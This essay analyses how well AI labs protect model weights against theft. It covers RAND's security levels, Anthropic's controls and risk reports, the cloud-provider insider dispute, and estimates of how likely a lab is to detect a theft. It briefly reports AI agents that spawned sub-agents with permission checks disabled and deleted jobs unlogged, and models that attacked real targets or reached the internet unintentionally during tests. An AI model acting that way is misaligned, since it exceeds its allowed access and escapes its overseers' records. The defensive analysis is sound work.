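The same bias affects the count of how victims found out. Routine checks are most likely to stop clumsy attempts early, and the table omits those attempts, so ordinary monitoring probably catches more than three in 17 of all attempts. It may catch a smaller share of the most skilful attempts, because the table also omits every advantage that no victim has discovered. A lab therefore cannot use the count as its probability of detecting an attempt.

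### What range the record supports

The working lives in the table run from 11 months to about 48 years, with a median of seven years. The average is about 11 years, but it falls below seven without Venona and Crypto AG, so it is a poor guide to how long an advantage lasts. The sample is also biased, because secrecy keeps long-lived advantages out of the record and historians take less interest in short-lived ones. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

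The ranges for particular methods are more informative. Among the spies, Pollard went undetected for little more than a year and Hanssen for 21 years. The bugs and cable taps lasted between 11 months and almost ten years. Most of the known network intrusions and exploited software flaws lasted between one and five years, although Volt Typhoon had been in some networks for at least five years.

Several victims missed an advantage for seven years or more even though they were looking for spies or bugs. The Americans repeatedly searched their Moscow embassy, and the FBI spent years hunting for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen. A top-tier adversary can therefore sometimes stay hidden that long from a capable and suspicious victim, though the record doesn't show how often this happens. Five years is not an upper limit for network intrusions, because an intrusion that began in 2015 and is still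 undiscovered would be missing from every figure given here.

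## What AI labs claim about the security of their weights

AI companies publish little about how they protect their model weights, because a detailed account would help a thief. They say only in general terms which attackers they expect to keep out. Anthropic has been unusually specific, and it concedes that it is not prepared for a state intelligence service that specifically targets it.

### RAND's attackers and levels

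RAND gave labs and governments a common way to describe such claims. It sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, numbers, time and money, and defined each Security Level by the class of attacker a lab at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers a lab should be able to stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 |
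| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal gangs and insiders | 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading state services | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

RAND's SL5 attacker has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of its SL4 attacker. The staff are also more skilled, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and with access and equipment that their state has built up over decades. The definition of SL5 therefore includes hidden advantages, and a lab that claims SL5 is saying it can withstand methods its own security staff may not know about.

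Differential cryptanalysis and BUSBY's software flaws stayed secret for a long time, which makes this assumption reasonable but doesn't show that any state has such a lead over AI labs today.

RAND's researchers looked for a real attack to illustrate each of their 38 methods. A small number of advanced methods used by states had no public example, so to allow for secrecy the researchers relied on several experts who testified that such attacks had happened. They then asked experts how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, showed them the draft scores, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores.

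The published scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The scores for criminal gangs are probably fairly reliable, because security companies routinely investigate gangs. Far fewer people know what a top-tier adversary can do, so a real one could be much stronger or weaker than the one RAND described.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a lab's other secrets. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, and few jobs require a full copy of them, whereas many employees need to know a model's architecture and an engineer can memorise it. The measures RAND lists for SL3 include letting people and programs use the model through an interface that returns answers without releasing the weights. But customers expect a commercial model to be available online, so a lab that sells access cannot keep the weights offline.

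### What Anthropic tries to stop

Anthropic calls the protections for its stronger models AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. This is the company's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. ASL-3 also covers safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic itself chose which attackers the standard is meant to stop.

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says it aims to make weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them. This aim does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, the ten or so non-state groups that have a state's resources and can build new attacks from zero-days, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

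These exceptions cover most of the spies and intruders who stayed hidden longest. Walker had continuing access to the keys he sold, so he would have counted as a sophisticated insider under a similar definition. The suspected Chinese spies in the BRICKSTORM campaign would fall under the exception for state programmes if they targeted Anthropic.

Anthropic has changed its reason for excluding state attackers from its security commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards it promises for its models. Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) quotes a version that excluded these attackers because testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".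 The earlier reasoning implied that a theft by a state would matter less, while in the later statement Anthropic concedes only that it could not be relied on to prevent one.

Anthropic kept these exceptions in its next risk report, which The Next Web dates to 14 August 2026. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company stated that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can yet defend against such attackers. Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, because it keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies and because attackers are improving faster than defences.

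Its other reason concerns distillation, which means imitating a model by questioning it. Anthropic is making this harder, for example by checking customers more carefully and by paraphrasing some of the model's reasoning before customers see it. As these measures improve, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### The ten controls

Anthropic listed ten controls in February and ten of the same kind in August. Several restrict who can reach the weights. A second employee must approve each access request. Staff log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page cannot copy, and only from company-managed devices. Users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system blocks sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with a valid password.

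Other controls limit what an intruder can do once inside. Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices and separates its more sensitive networks from the rest. Cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area. The company collects its logs centrally and uses software to look for unusual activity.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which makes large files such as model weights slower to steal, as RAND had suggested. Anthropic's report doesn't state the limit, but if a model's weights filled two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes per second, or in 23 days at one megabyte per second. A slower copy gives the company more time to notice, although an intruder who stayed for 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, would have time to make the 23-day copy 17 times.

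The controls would make most thefts much harder, but the older cases suggest where they might fail. Two-person approval would stop an employee who had no reason to ask for the weights, but it would do less against one like Walker, whose job required access and whose colleagues would have approved it. The rule about approved software covers employees' devices, but BRICKSTORM's operators hid on network appliances and servers.

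Outsiders can't judge how fully Anthropic has implemented these controls. In February the company removed part of its note on two-person approval from the public version. In August, according to the blog's summary, it removed caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redactions are sensible because a public list of gaps would help attackers, but they also mean that readers should assume most of the ten controls have exceptions.

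### What the other labs have said

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a safety framework in 2025 and may have changed it since. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended protection in line with SL2 for models that could help substantially with certain weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These were targets, so an outsider can't tell from them which level the company had reached.

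xAI claimed enough security to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information, which is close to Anthropic's position. OpenAI's framework required stronger security for models above a threshold it called High, and listed practices such as restricted access and layered defences. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording leaves a lot of room, since almost any strong security measure costs money and slows researchers down.

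More recent information concerns staff and buildings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the NSA sits on its board. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

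Anthropic has recruited former intelligence officers to watch for risks among its own staff. In a filing before its shares went on sale, it told investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and would probably continue to. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure its employees. Its security standard only partly covers these insider threats.

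These measures suggest that the companies take espionage seriously, and they have reason to. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that have worried the industry. But a turnstile can't stop an intruder on the network, and hiring a distinguished former spy doesn't show what he has been able to change. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance", which describes its priorities without identifying any attacker it expects to stop.

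Less capable attackers have also got into OpenAI. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into its internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article on AI companies' defences. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security company, more recently broke in with the help of Claude.

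Getting into a company is much easier than getting its weights, so neither break-in shows that the weights could have been stolen. But the Hacktron case raises a problem for RAND's 2024 scale, which defines attackers by how many people, how much time and how much money they have. If three people with a capable model can do what used to take ten, a lab's defences can become inadequate against the attackers they were designed to stop, even if the lab hasn't weakened them.

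### The December 2026 assessments

The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, drawing on security reviews that outsiders have not seen. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report. Faisal relays Anthropic's objection that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), however, credits RAND only with writing the standards that the reviewers used.

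The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating was too harsh. An assessor who can't examine a company's systems may miss good defences that the company doesn't disclose. The assessor may also give credit for a control that is documented but fails in practice, as the laboratory that certified Juniper's software did.

Anthropic's published account suggests a similar rating. RAND's SL3 is meant to deal with insiders as well as criminal gangs, but Anthropic leaves out insiders with access to the systems that process weights, who are the people best placed to steal them. By its own description, the company probably falls somewhat short of a full SL3, as Brianna Rosen said on the record. The shortfall may be small, since SL3 calls for reducing the risk from insiders rather than eliminating it, and Anthropic's two-person approval and staff vetting do reduce it. *Closing the AI Security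 Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

None of these sources suggests that either company has reached SL4, the level meant to withstand routine state operations. The disagreement is over whether the companies can reliably stop criminals and insiders. Anthropic says the reviewers marked it down unfairly, but it has also said that a state service targeting it could get through.

Mehta reports that Rosen thinks the companies should isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures would slow the development of new models, and a company that adopted them alone would risk losing ground to its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its study, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would at least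 impose the delay on every American lab. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies, because otherwise they might have to defend against attacks they have never been told about.

### Whether a lab can be safer than its data centres

Labs run their models largely on other companies' computers. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that a lab's weights are therefore at most as secure as the companies that host them. He directed the argument at Anthropic, which had promised in its policy to protect against "corporate espionage teams". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude from many of their data centres, and at least two of them compete with Anthropic in AI.

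If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's staff could walk up to the machines running Claude. The company also controls the cameras and the building's entry records. Protecting a computer against somebody with unlimited physical access is extremely difficult. Habryka concluded that a competent team could extract the weights, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its promise. He did not consider the choice especially reckless, but thought Anthropic had promised too much in its policy.

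Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a policy update of 14 May had addressed this by excluding sophisticated insiders.

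Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, gave the same answer in public. He considered executive-backed theft by a cloud provider outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a plan while AI was no more capable than it was then. Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

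Much of the argument was about the word "insider". Habryka and the people he had consulted took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky took it to mean anyone with authorised access, which is how he read guidance from the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's meaning would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to the systems that process weights, and that data-centre executives plainly had such access.

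The difference in numbers matters for espionage, whoever is right about the wording. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of working secretly for a foreign state. The chance that at least one is a spy is then less than 1 percent among 75 people and about 22 percent among 2,500. A technician who can enter a building may still be unable to copy anything useful. But a state intelligence service would not need an executive's approval. It could recruit one of the provider's employees or break into the provider's network, and the provider has many more people and machines to target than the lab does.

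Habryka's general point is sound, but a lab can be safer than its data centres if the hardware keeps the weights encrypted whenever they are outside a protected part of the chip. Anthropic has written about what this would require, and Habryka noted that data centres had not yet adopted most of it as standard practice. His claim that Anthropic had broken its policy is weaker, because it depends on a definition that the policy never stated.

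Karnofsky said he would press for a clearer version. The February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems and doesn't say whether a cloud provider's employees count. It also still lists corporate espionage among the threats Anthropic defends against. By August the company was citing its computing providers' uneven security as a reason the weights would become harder to protect, which concedes part of Habryka's argument.

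### Stopping a thief, noticing one and having seen none

A lab that calls its weights secure may mean that it would stop a particular attacker, that it would notice the attacker, or that it has seen no theft. Each claim needs different evidence, though people often treat them as interchangeable. A lab can support a claim to stop attackers by hiring skilled people to try to break in and showing that they fail. To show that it would notice a theft, it has to let some of them succeed and count how often its staff raise the alarm. It can say it has seen no theft as long as nobody has raised the alarm.

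Most public claims are about stopping attackers. Anthropic says it would stop most non-state attackers, and xAI has said much the same. Anthropic also specifies which attackers it does not claim to stop. Google DeepMind sets goals for stopping attackers in its framework, while OpenAI and Meta promise protective measures in theirs without naming the attackers those measures would stop.

AI labs make fewer and vaguer claims about detecting theft than about preventing it. Anthropic says that its limits on outgoing data make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", and that its monitoring allows "rapid identification of suspicious patterns". It does not estimate how often it would catch a thief, or which kinds of thieves it would catch. Most of its ten controls are meant to keep people out, and only the data limits and the central monitoring do much to reveal someone who has got in.

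In the dispute over cloud providers, Habryka suspected that Anthropic was relying on detection. His best guess was that the company thought a provider could not steal the weights without a very high chance of getting caught. That would be a reasonable argument about Amazon or Google, which would face lawsuits and lose customers if caught. A foreign intelligence service has much less to lose and might value the weights enough to accept the risk.

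Anthropic's record of noticing other problems in 2026 was mixed. An outside tip alerted it to the contractors with a stray key. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models attacked real targets during tests. By the company's account, the earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asks the company, "are you sure you would notice?" and counts 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended access to the internet.

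In another case, an employee set an AI agent to work on computers with access to very sensitive resources, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it, because it has no record of what the agents did. The blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, points out that the company learned of these agents only because of the damage. Copying a file would cause no such damage, so it could go unnoticed.

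These failures show that a well-funded company with a strong interest in monitoring can miss something for months even when no one is trying to hide it. They don't measure how well Anthropic would detect a theft of its weights, because they involved systems for watching its models and contractors, while a separate security team looks for intruders with different tools. Anthropic disclosed most of the failures voluntarily, and other labs may have had similar ones without disclosing them.

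Outside testing could make a vague claim about detection useful. Anthropic let a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spend three weeks trying to get around the system that monitors its models. The researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A similar test, in which outsiders tried to steal a dummy file the size of a model's weights, would show how often the security team noticed an attempted theft. The results would cover only methods the testers knew, so they would be weak evidence of how often the team would notice a top-tier adversary with better ones.

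AI labs' public claims to have seen no theft are narrow. Anthropic's assurance that nobody took model weights covered only the contractors in the April incident, whose means of access the company had identified. OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times did not address whether anyone had stolen its weights.

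## How much a clean record shows about stolen weights

A clean record is some evidence that a lab's weights have not been stolen, because the lab might have noticed a theft. That evidence is strong if the lab would notice nearly every theft, but weak if it would miss most of them, however carefully its staff have looked.

If 1,000 labs each have a 20 percent chance of having had their weights stolen, then on average 200 are victims and 800 are not. If victims notice 90 percent of thefts, 180 of the 200 know they were robbed and 20 do not. That leaves 820 labs with clean records, 20 of them victims, so a lab with a clean record has about a 2.4 percent chance of being a victim. If victims notice only 30 percent of thefts, 140 of the 940 labs with clean records are victims, and the chance is about 14.9 percent.

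In general, let p be the chance of a theft before anyone looks at the record, and d the detection probability. If the lab raises no false alarms, the chance of a theft given a clean record is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

The detection probability, d, rises with the time since the theft. Suppose a thief copied the weights on the first day of the year and victims take five years on average to notice. If they are equally likely to notice at any moment, the chance that they still haven't after t years is e^(−t/5). After one year that is 82 percent, so d is 18 percent, and a clean record lowers an initial suspicion of 20 percent only to about 17 percent. Five clean years lower it to 8.4 percent. If the theft could have happened on any day of the first year, a clean record at the end of that year lowers the suspicion only to about 18.5 percent.

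All these inputs are illustrative. An average delay of five years would be plausible given how long known spies and intruders went undetected, but nobody outside the intelligence services can measure d for a top-tier adversary. The 20 percent starting chance is also invented. The table shows the chance that remains after a clean record for three different starting chances.

| Chance of a theft before looking at the record | d = 18% | d = 30% | d = 90% |
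|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 41.2% | 9.1% |

When d is low, an optimist who started at 5 percent and a pessimist who started at 50 percent would still disagree about as much after seeing a clean record as they did before.

A single value of d also hides large differences between attackers. Suppose criminals have robbed 100 of the 1,000 labs and a top-tier adversary has robbed another 100. The labs notice 90 of the criminal thefts and 10 of the adversary's. That leaves 900 labs with clean records, including 10 victims of criminals and 90 victims of the adversary. For a lab in this group, the chance of a criminal theft has fallen from 10 percent to about 1 percent, but the chance of a theft by the adversary is still 10 percent. Its clean record is therefore no evidence that it has escaped the thief it should worry about most.

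The assumption of no false alarms is unrealistic, since security teams get many alerts and dismiss most of them. Dismissing an alert lowers d only if the alert was real, as it was when an FBI office filed away the report from John Walker's former wife.

### How stealing weights compares with codebreaking

A thief who wants model weights has to move a very large file out of a building or a data centre, whereas codebreaking left the Germans no outgoing traffic to inspect. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes. She called stealing them "non-trivial but possible". If a lab capped outgoing transfers at 10 megabytes a second, two terabytes would take about 2.3 days to copy, which would give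 an alert security team a chance to step in.

Thieves have moved that much data before. Toner describes an April 2026 breach in which hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, then posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At another company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A lab probably watches its weights more closely than these companies watched their data, but a file's size protects it only if somebody has set a limit on transfers and responds when one reaches it.

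Running a stolen model also takes computers. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 15 Nvidia H200 chips, which a government could easily hide. Serving thousands of analysts, or running enough copies to speed up AI research, would take far more chips, and China has fewer to spare than the United States. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis which estimated that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent. The shortage would limit how much China could do with a stolen model, but it would do little to reveal the theft, because a country with 14 percent of the world's capacity can run one more model without attracting attention.

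A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, two of the researchers behind RAND's study, warned in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that someone could steal and misuse weights without anyone knowing.

The thief can also use the copy without doing the lab any visible harm. The Allies had to use their Enigma decrypts at sea, where the Germans could count the ships they lost. If an intelligence agency used a stolen model to translate intercepted messages or write malicious software, the lab might never get the kind of evidence that Maertens explained away.

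The calculation with a constant chance of discovery therefore suits a wiretap better than a theft of weights, which is easiest to notice during the copying. Suppose a lab has a 40 percent chance of noticing the transfer as it happens and, if it misses it, a 5 percent chance each year of learning about it some other way. Then d, the chance that the lab has discovered the theft, is 43 percent after one year and 54 percent after five. If the lab finds nothing, an initial suspicion of 20 percent falls to 12.5 percent after the first year but only to about 10.4 percent by the fifth. If this is closer to the truth, good monitoring of outgoing data should reassure a lab more than a long wait without bad news.

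### How long a stolen model stays useful

The Allies had to hide for years that they had broken Enigma, but a thief who has copied model weights may need only months of secrecy, because newer models soon overtake the copy.

One way to estimate how long a stolen copy stays useful is to ask when the thief could have downloaded an equally good model for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each major open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and finds the first day a public closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. For four other prominent releases since 2024, the lag ranged from 71 to 175 days.

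Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. A stolen model may therefore keep its lead for most of a year.

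Even so, a victim would usually notice too late. If victims take five years on average to notice a theft, and are equally likely to notice at any moment, they notice 5 percent of thefts within 93 days and 15 percent within ten months. If they take one year on average, they notice about 22 percent within 93 days. The suspected Chinese spies in the BRICKSTORM campaign stayed undetected for an average of 393 days, about four times as long as Raschka's lag. If a lab took a year to discover a theft, the thief might already have had most of the benefit.

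Rapid progress also makes a clean record weaker evidence, because the model most worth stealing is the newest, which has been at risk for the shortest time. A lab that takes five years on average to notice a theft would have only a 3 percent chance of noticing one within two months. If it had put the chance that the model was stolen at 20 percent, two months with no sign of theft would lower that only to about 19.5 percent. A lab may have good reason to think nobody stole a model it released three years ago, but few people would still want it.

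Raschka's lag probably understates how long some models stay useful, because it covers only models the public can use. He notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. The Next Web describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. An intruder who copied a model like that could be ahead of the public for more than three months.

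Some benefits also outlast the lead. A thief who uses the copy to help build a better model keeps that model. He can also study the copy for weaknesses while the lab's customers still rely on the original. In Nevo and Lahav's example, criminals with the weights of a bank's fraud detector could work out what it flags and avoid detection.

Developers also can't see how a stolen model is used. Anthropic describes hackers whose methods matched public reports about a Russian espionage group. They used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it until the products missed it. Anthropic could see and disrupt some of this work because the hackers were using Claude through its service. With their own copy, they could have continued without Anthropic seeing. Open-weight models offer the same privacy, so the advantage of a stolen model again depends on how far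 open-weight models lag behind it.

### What labs have noticed so far

Public incidents at AI companies give some evidence about how well the companies detect intruders. None involved a proven theft of a leading closed model's weights, and most of the intruders were much weaker than a top-tier adversary.

The New York Times reported the 2023 break-in at OpenAI in July 2024, between about 6 and 18 months after it happened. OpenAI could have known much sooner, so the delay doesn't measure its ability to detect an intruder. But an outsider who took OpenAI's silence in early 2024 as a sign that nothing had happened would have been wrong, so a lab's public silence is weaker evidence than its private records.

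Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips. Prosecutors announced his arrest in 2024, and in January 2026 he became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Google is one of the most experienced companies in computer security, yet Ding kept copying from one year into the next. He had permission to see at least some sensitive material, which made his copying harder to distinguish from work. Documents are also far smaller than model weights, so his case is weak evidence of whether Google would have noticed several terabytes leaving.

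The contractors' access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better test of monitoring, because every question they sent the model passed through systems Anthropic could in principle watch. The press accounts appear to describe the incident in Anthropic's August risk report, since the vendors, the model and the dates fit. According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg reported their access two weeks later.

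Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. They had been using the model continuously and reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access and had no evidence that the access reached its core systems.

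Anthropic acted quickly after an outsider told it where to look, but its own monitoring had missed about two weeks of regular use of one of its most closely guarded models. The users weren't spies, and they had told at least some other people what they were doing. A state intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet, so there might have been no tip.

This is still only indirect evidence about weight theft, because Anthropic may watch its weights much more closely than a vendor's traffic. But labs could see less of what happened at their suppliers than in their own systems, and this was a recurring weakness in 2026. Mercor was also a supplier, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic traces its models' unintended internet access to a mistake in the setup of a third party's test environment.

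Toner lists four things a thief might want from an AI company: the models themselves, and the algorithms, data and hardware needed to make them. Her examples of known thefts cover the last three (OpenAI's research information, Mercor's data and Google's chip designs), but she gives no example of a stolen model. That could mean that companies protect their weights better than anything else, as they should, or that thieves who took weights were more skilled and left less evidence. Known incidents don't show which explanation is right, because they include only detected thefts.

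### Whether China would copy models it had already stolen

Chinese companies have worked hard to learn from American models by questioning them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its questions with unrelated traffic to avoid notice.

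The continued distillation of Claude looks like good evidence that China does not have the weights, since a country that had them would seem to have little reason to keep distilling the model. A company with a copy of Claude could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, without fake accounts or the risk of being cut off. It could also modify the model directly. Distillation gives a company much less. As Toner told the senators, it can speed up parts of training but cannot reproduce a model wholesale.

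Distillation continued after February. Anthropic's September report mentions an illicit distillation case involving its newer Fable or Mythos-class models, and American intelligence agencies issued their warning about Chinese distillation the same month. If China had acquired the weights of these models and passed them to its companies, the companies should have had less reason to keep questioning the models. Moonshot's best model was still 93 days behind the leading closed models in December, which is consistent with the company learning from its rivals' public products.

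The argument assumes, however, that an intelligence service would share the weights it stole, and a service would have strong reasons not to. A company that received the weights would have to let engineers work with them, and those engineers change jobs, talk to colleagues and publish papers. DeepSeek and Moonshot also release their own models' weights, so foreign researchers could examine them for signs that they were derived from stolen ones. During the Second World War, the US Navy's operational commands did not know that Ultra existed, even though they were fighting the U-boats. A service that had spent years getting into a lab might be just as unwilling to risk its access to help a private company.

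It could instead keep the model for itself, or pass it only to the military and security users that Anthropic has warned about. Chinese companies would then know nothing about it and would keep querying Claude as before.

Chinese companies' close ties to the state don't show whether an intelligence service would share a stolen model with them. Just Security cites dozens of army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, as well as research on how China's policy of combining military and civilian development moves technology from commercial labs to the armed forces. Most of this evidence is about technology moving from companies to the military, and a stolen model would have to move the other way. The contracts are a slight reason to doubt that the army as a whole has anything better than DeepSeek's models, but a small agency could still have a better one and keep it from other units.

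A government that wants to overtake the United States in AI would give up much of the value of a stolen model by hiding it from the people best able to build on it. Its intelligence service could instead run the model itself and give companies only its answers as training data, without saying where they came from. The companies would then have less need to query American models, although they might continue in order to reach newer ones. Continued queries would also provide cover by explaining why a Chinese model resembled Claude. The Allies created similar cover when they sent an aircraft over a ship they had already found through decrypts. There is no public evidence that China is doing this.

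Chinese companies might also keep querying American models even if they had stolen weights. Claude's answers are computed on Anthropic's chips, which spares the companies their own limited supply. A company with a stolen copy of Claude would still have reason to query newer versions, as well as OpenAI's and Google's models, from which Chinese companies have also tried to extract answers.

The formula for a clean record can also show how strongly the continuing campaigns count as evidence against a theft. Suppose the companies would stop if they received a stolen model, and an intelligence service that had one would share it a quarter of the time. The campaigns are then as informative as a clean record with a detection probability of 25 percent, and they reduce a suspicion of 20 percent to 15.8 percent. If the service would share three times out of four, the suspicion falls to 5.9 percent.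 For a recent theft, the lower chance of sharing seems closer to the truth, because intelligence services have protected such sources carefully in the past. The campaigns are better evidence against a theft that China's AI industry has been exploiting openly for a year or more, because a secret shared so widely would be hard to keep. They are not evidence about whether Russia or any other country has stolen a model.

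A lab cannot learn much about its own security from how fast its rivals are improving. Some people argue that Chinese companies catch up so quickly that they must be stealing, but Toner warns against assuming this. She credits Chinese researchers with real innovation, and thinks several other causes, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much as distillation. One would expect a three-month lag from capable engineers who read the same research, hire from the same pool and query their competitors' models, even if they stole no weights.

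## Planning for a theft that has not been noticed

A lab that can't tell whether someone has copied its weights still has to decide how to protect the next model and what to do with the current one. Security specialists' rule for this situation is "assume breach", which means running an organisation as if a capable intruder were already inside. The lab doesn't have to believe this has happened, but it asks what an intruder could reach, how it would detect them, and which of its plans would fail if they had already taken what they wanted.

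The best-known statement of the rule came from Debora Plunkett, who headed the NSA directorate that protects national security networks. According to eWeek, she told a forum on 16 December 2010 that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Fox News quoted her as expecting the most sophisticated adversaries to "go unnoticed on our networks".

WikiLeaks had recently begun publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Plunkett would not discuss the leak, but it showed the danger of protecting only an organisation's outer boundary. eWeek's *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* explains that Chelsea Manning, the soldier who copied the cables, could read them because the system was open to anyone on the secure network, whether or not their job required access.

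The security blog Securosis called the task of redesigning everything on this assumption "mind-boggling", and guessed that the NSA's strategy relied on compartmentalization and recovery. Recovery is of limited use to an AI lab, which can rebuild its servers but can't take back a stolen copy of its weights. The lab therefore has to put more effort into limiting what an intruder can take.

### What a lab would change

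A lab would start by keeping fewer copies of its weights and letting fewer people reach them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. The security team has to watch every such copy. Removing these copies slows researchers down, because to examine or modify a model they then have to use a restricted system or wait for a colleague's approval.

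A lab needs to keep its logs until the intruder's methods become known, so that it can search them for signs of a theft. It also needs a copy that an intruder can't edit. The lifetimes of BUSBY's zero-days suggest how long to keep the logs. If thieves used each flaw on the day they found it, then by the time the flaw became public, a lab that kept logs for 90 days would still have records of the theft in only about 3.5 percent of cases. With 18 months of logs the figure would be about a quarter, and with five years about half. Storing that much costs money, and the logs become worth stealing because they show what everybody at the lab is working on.

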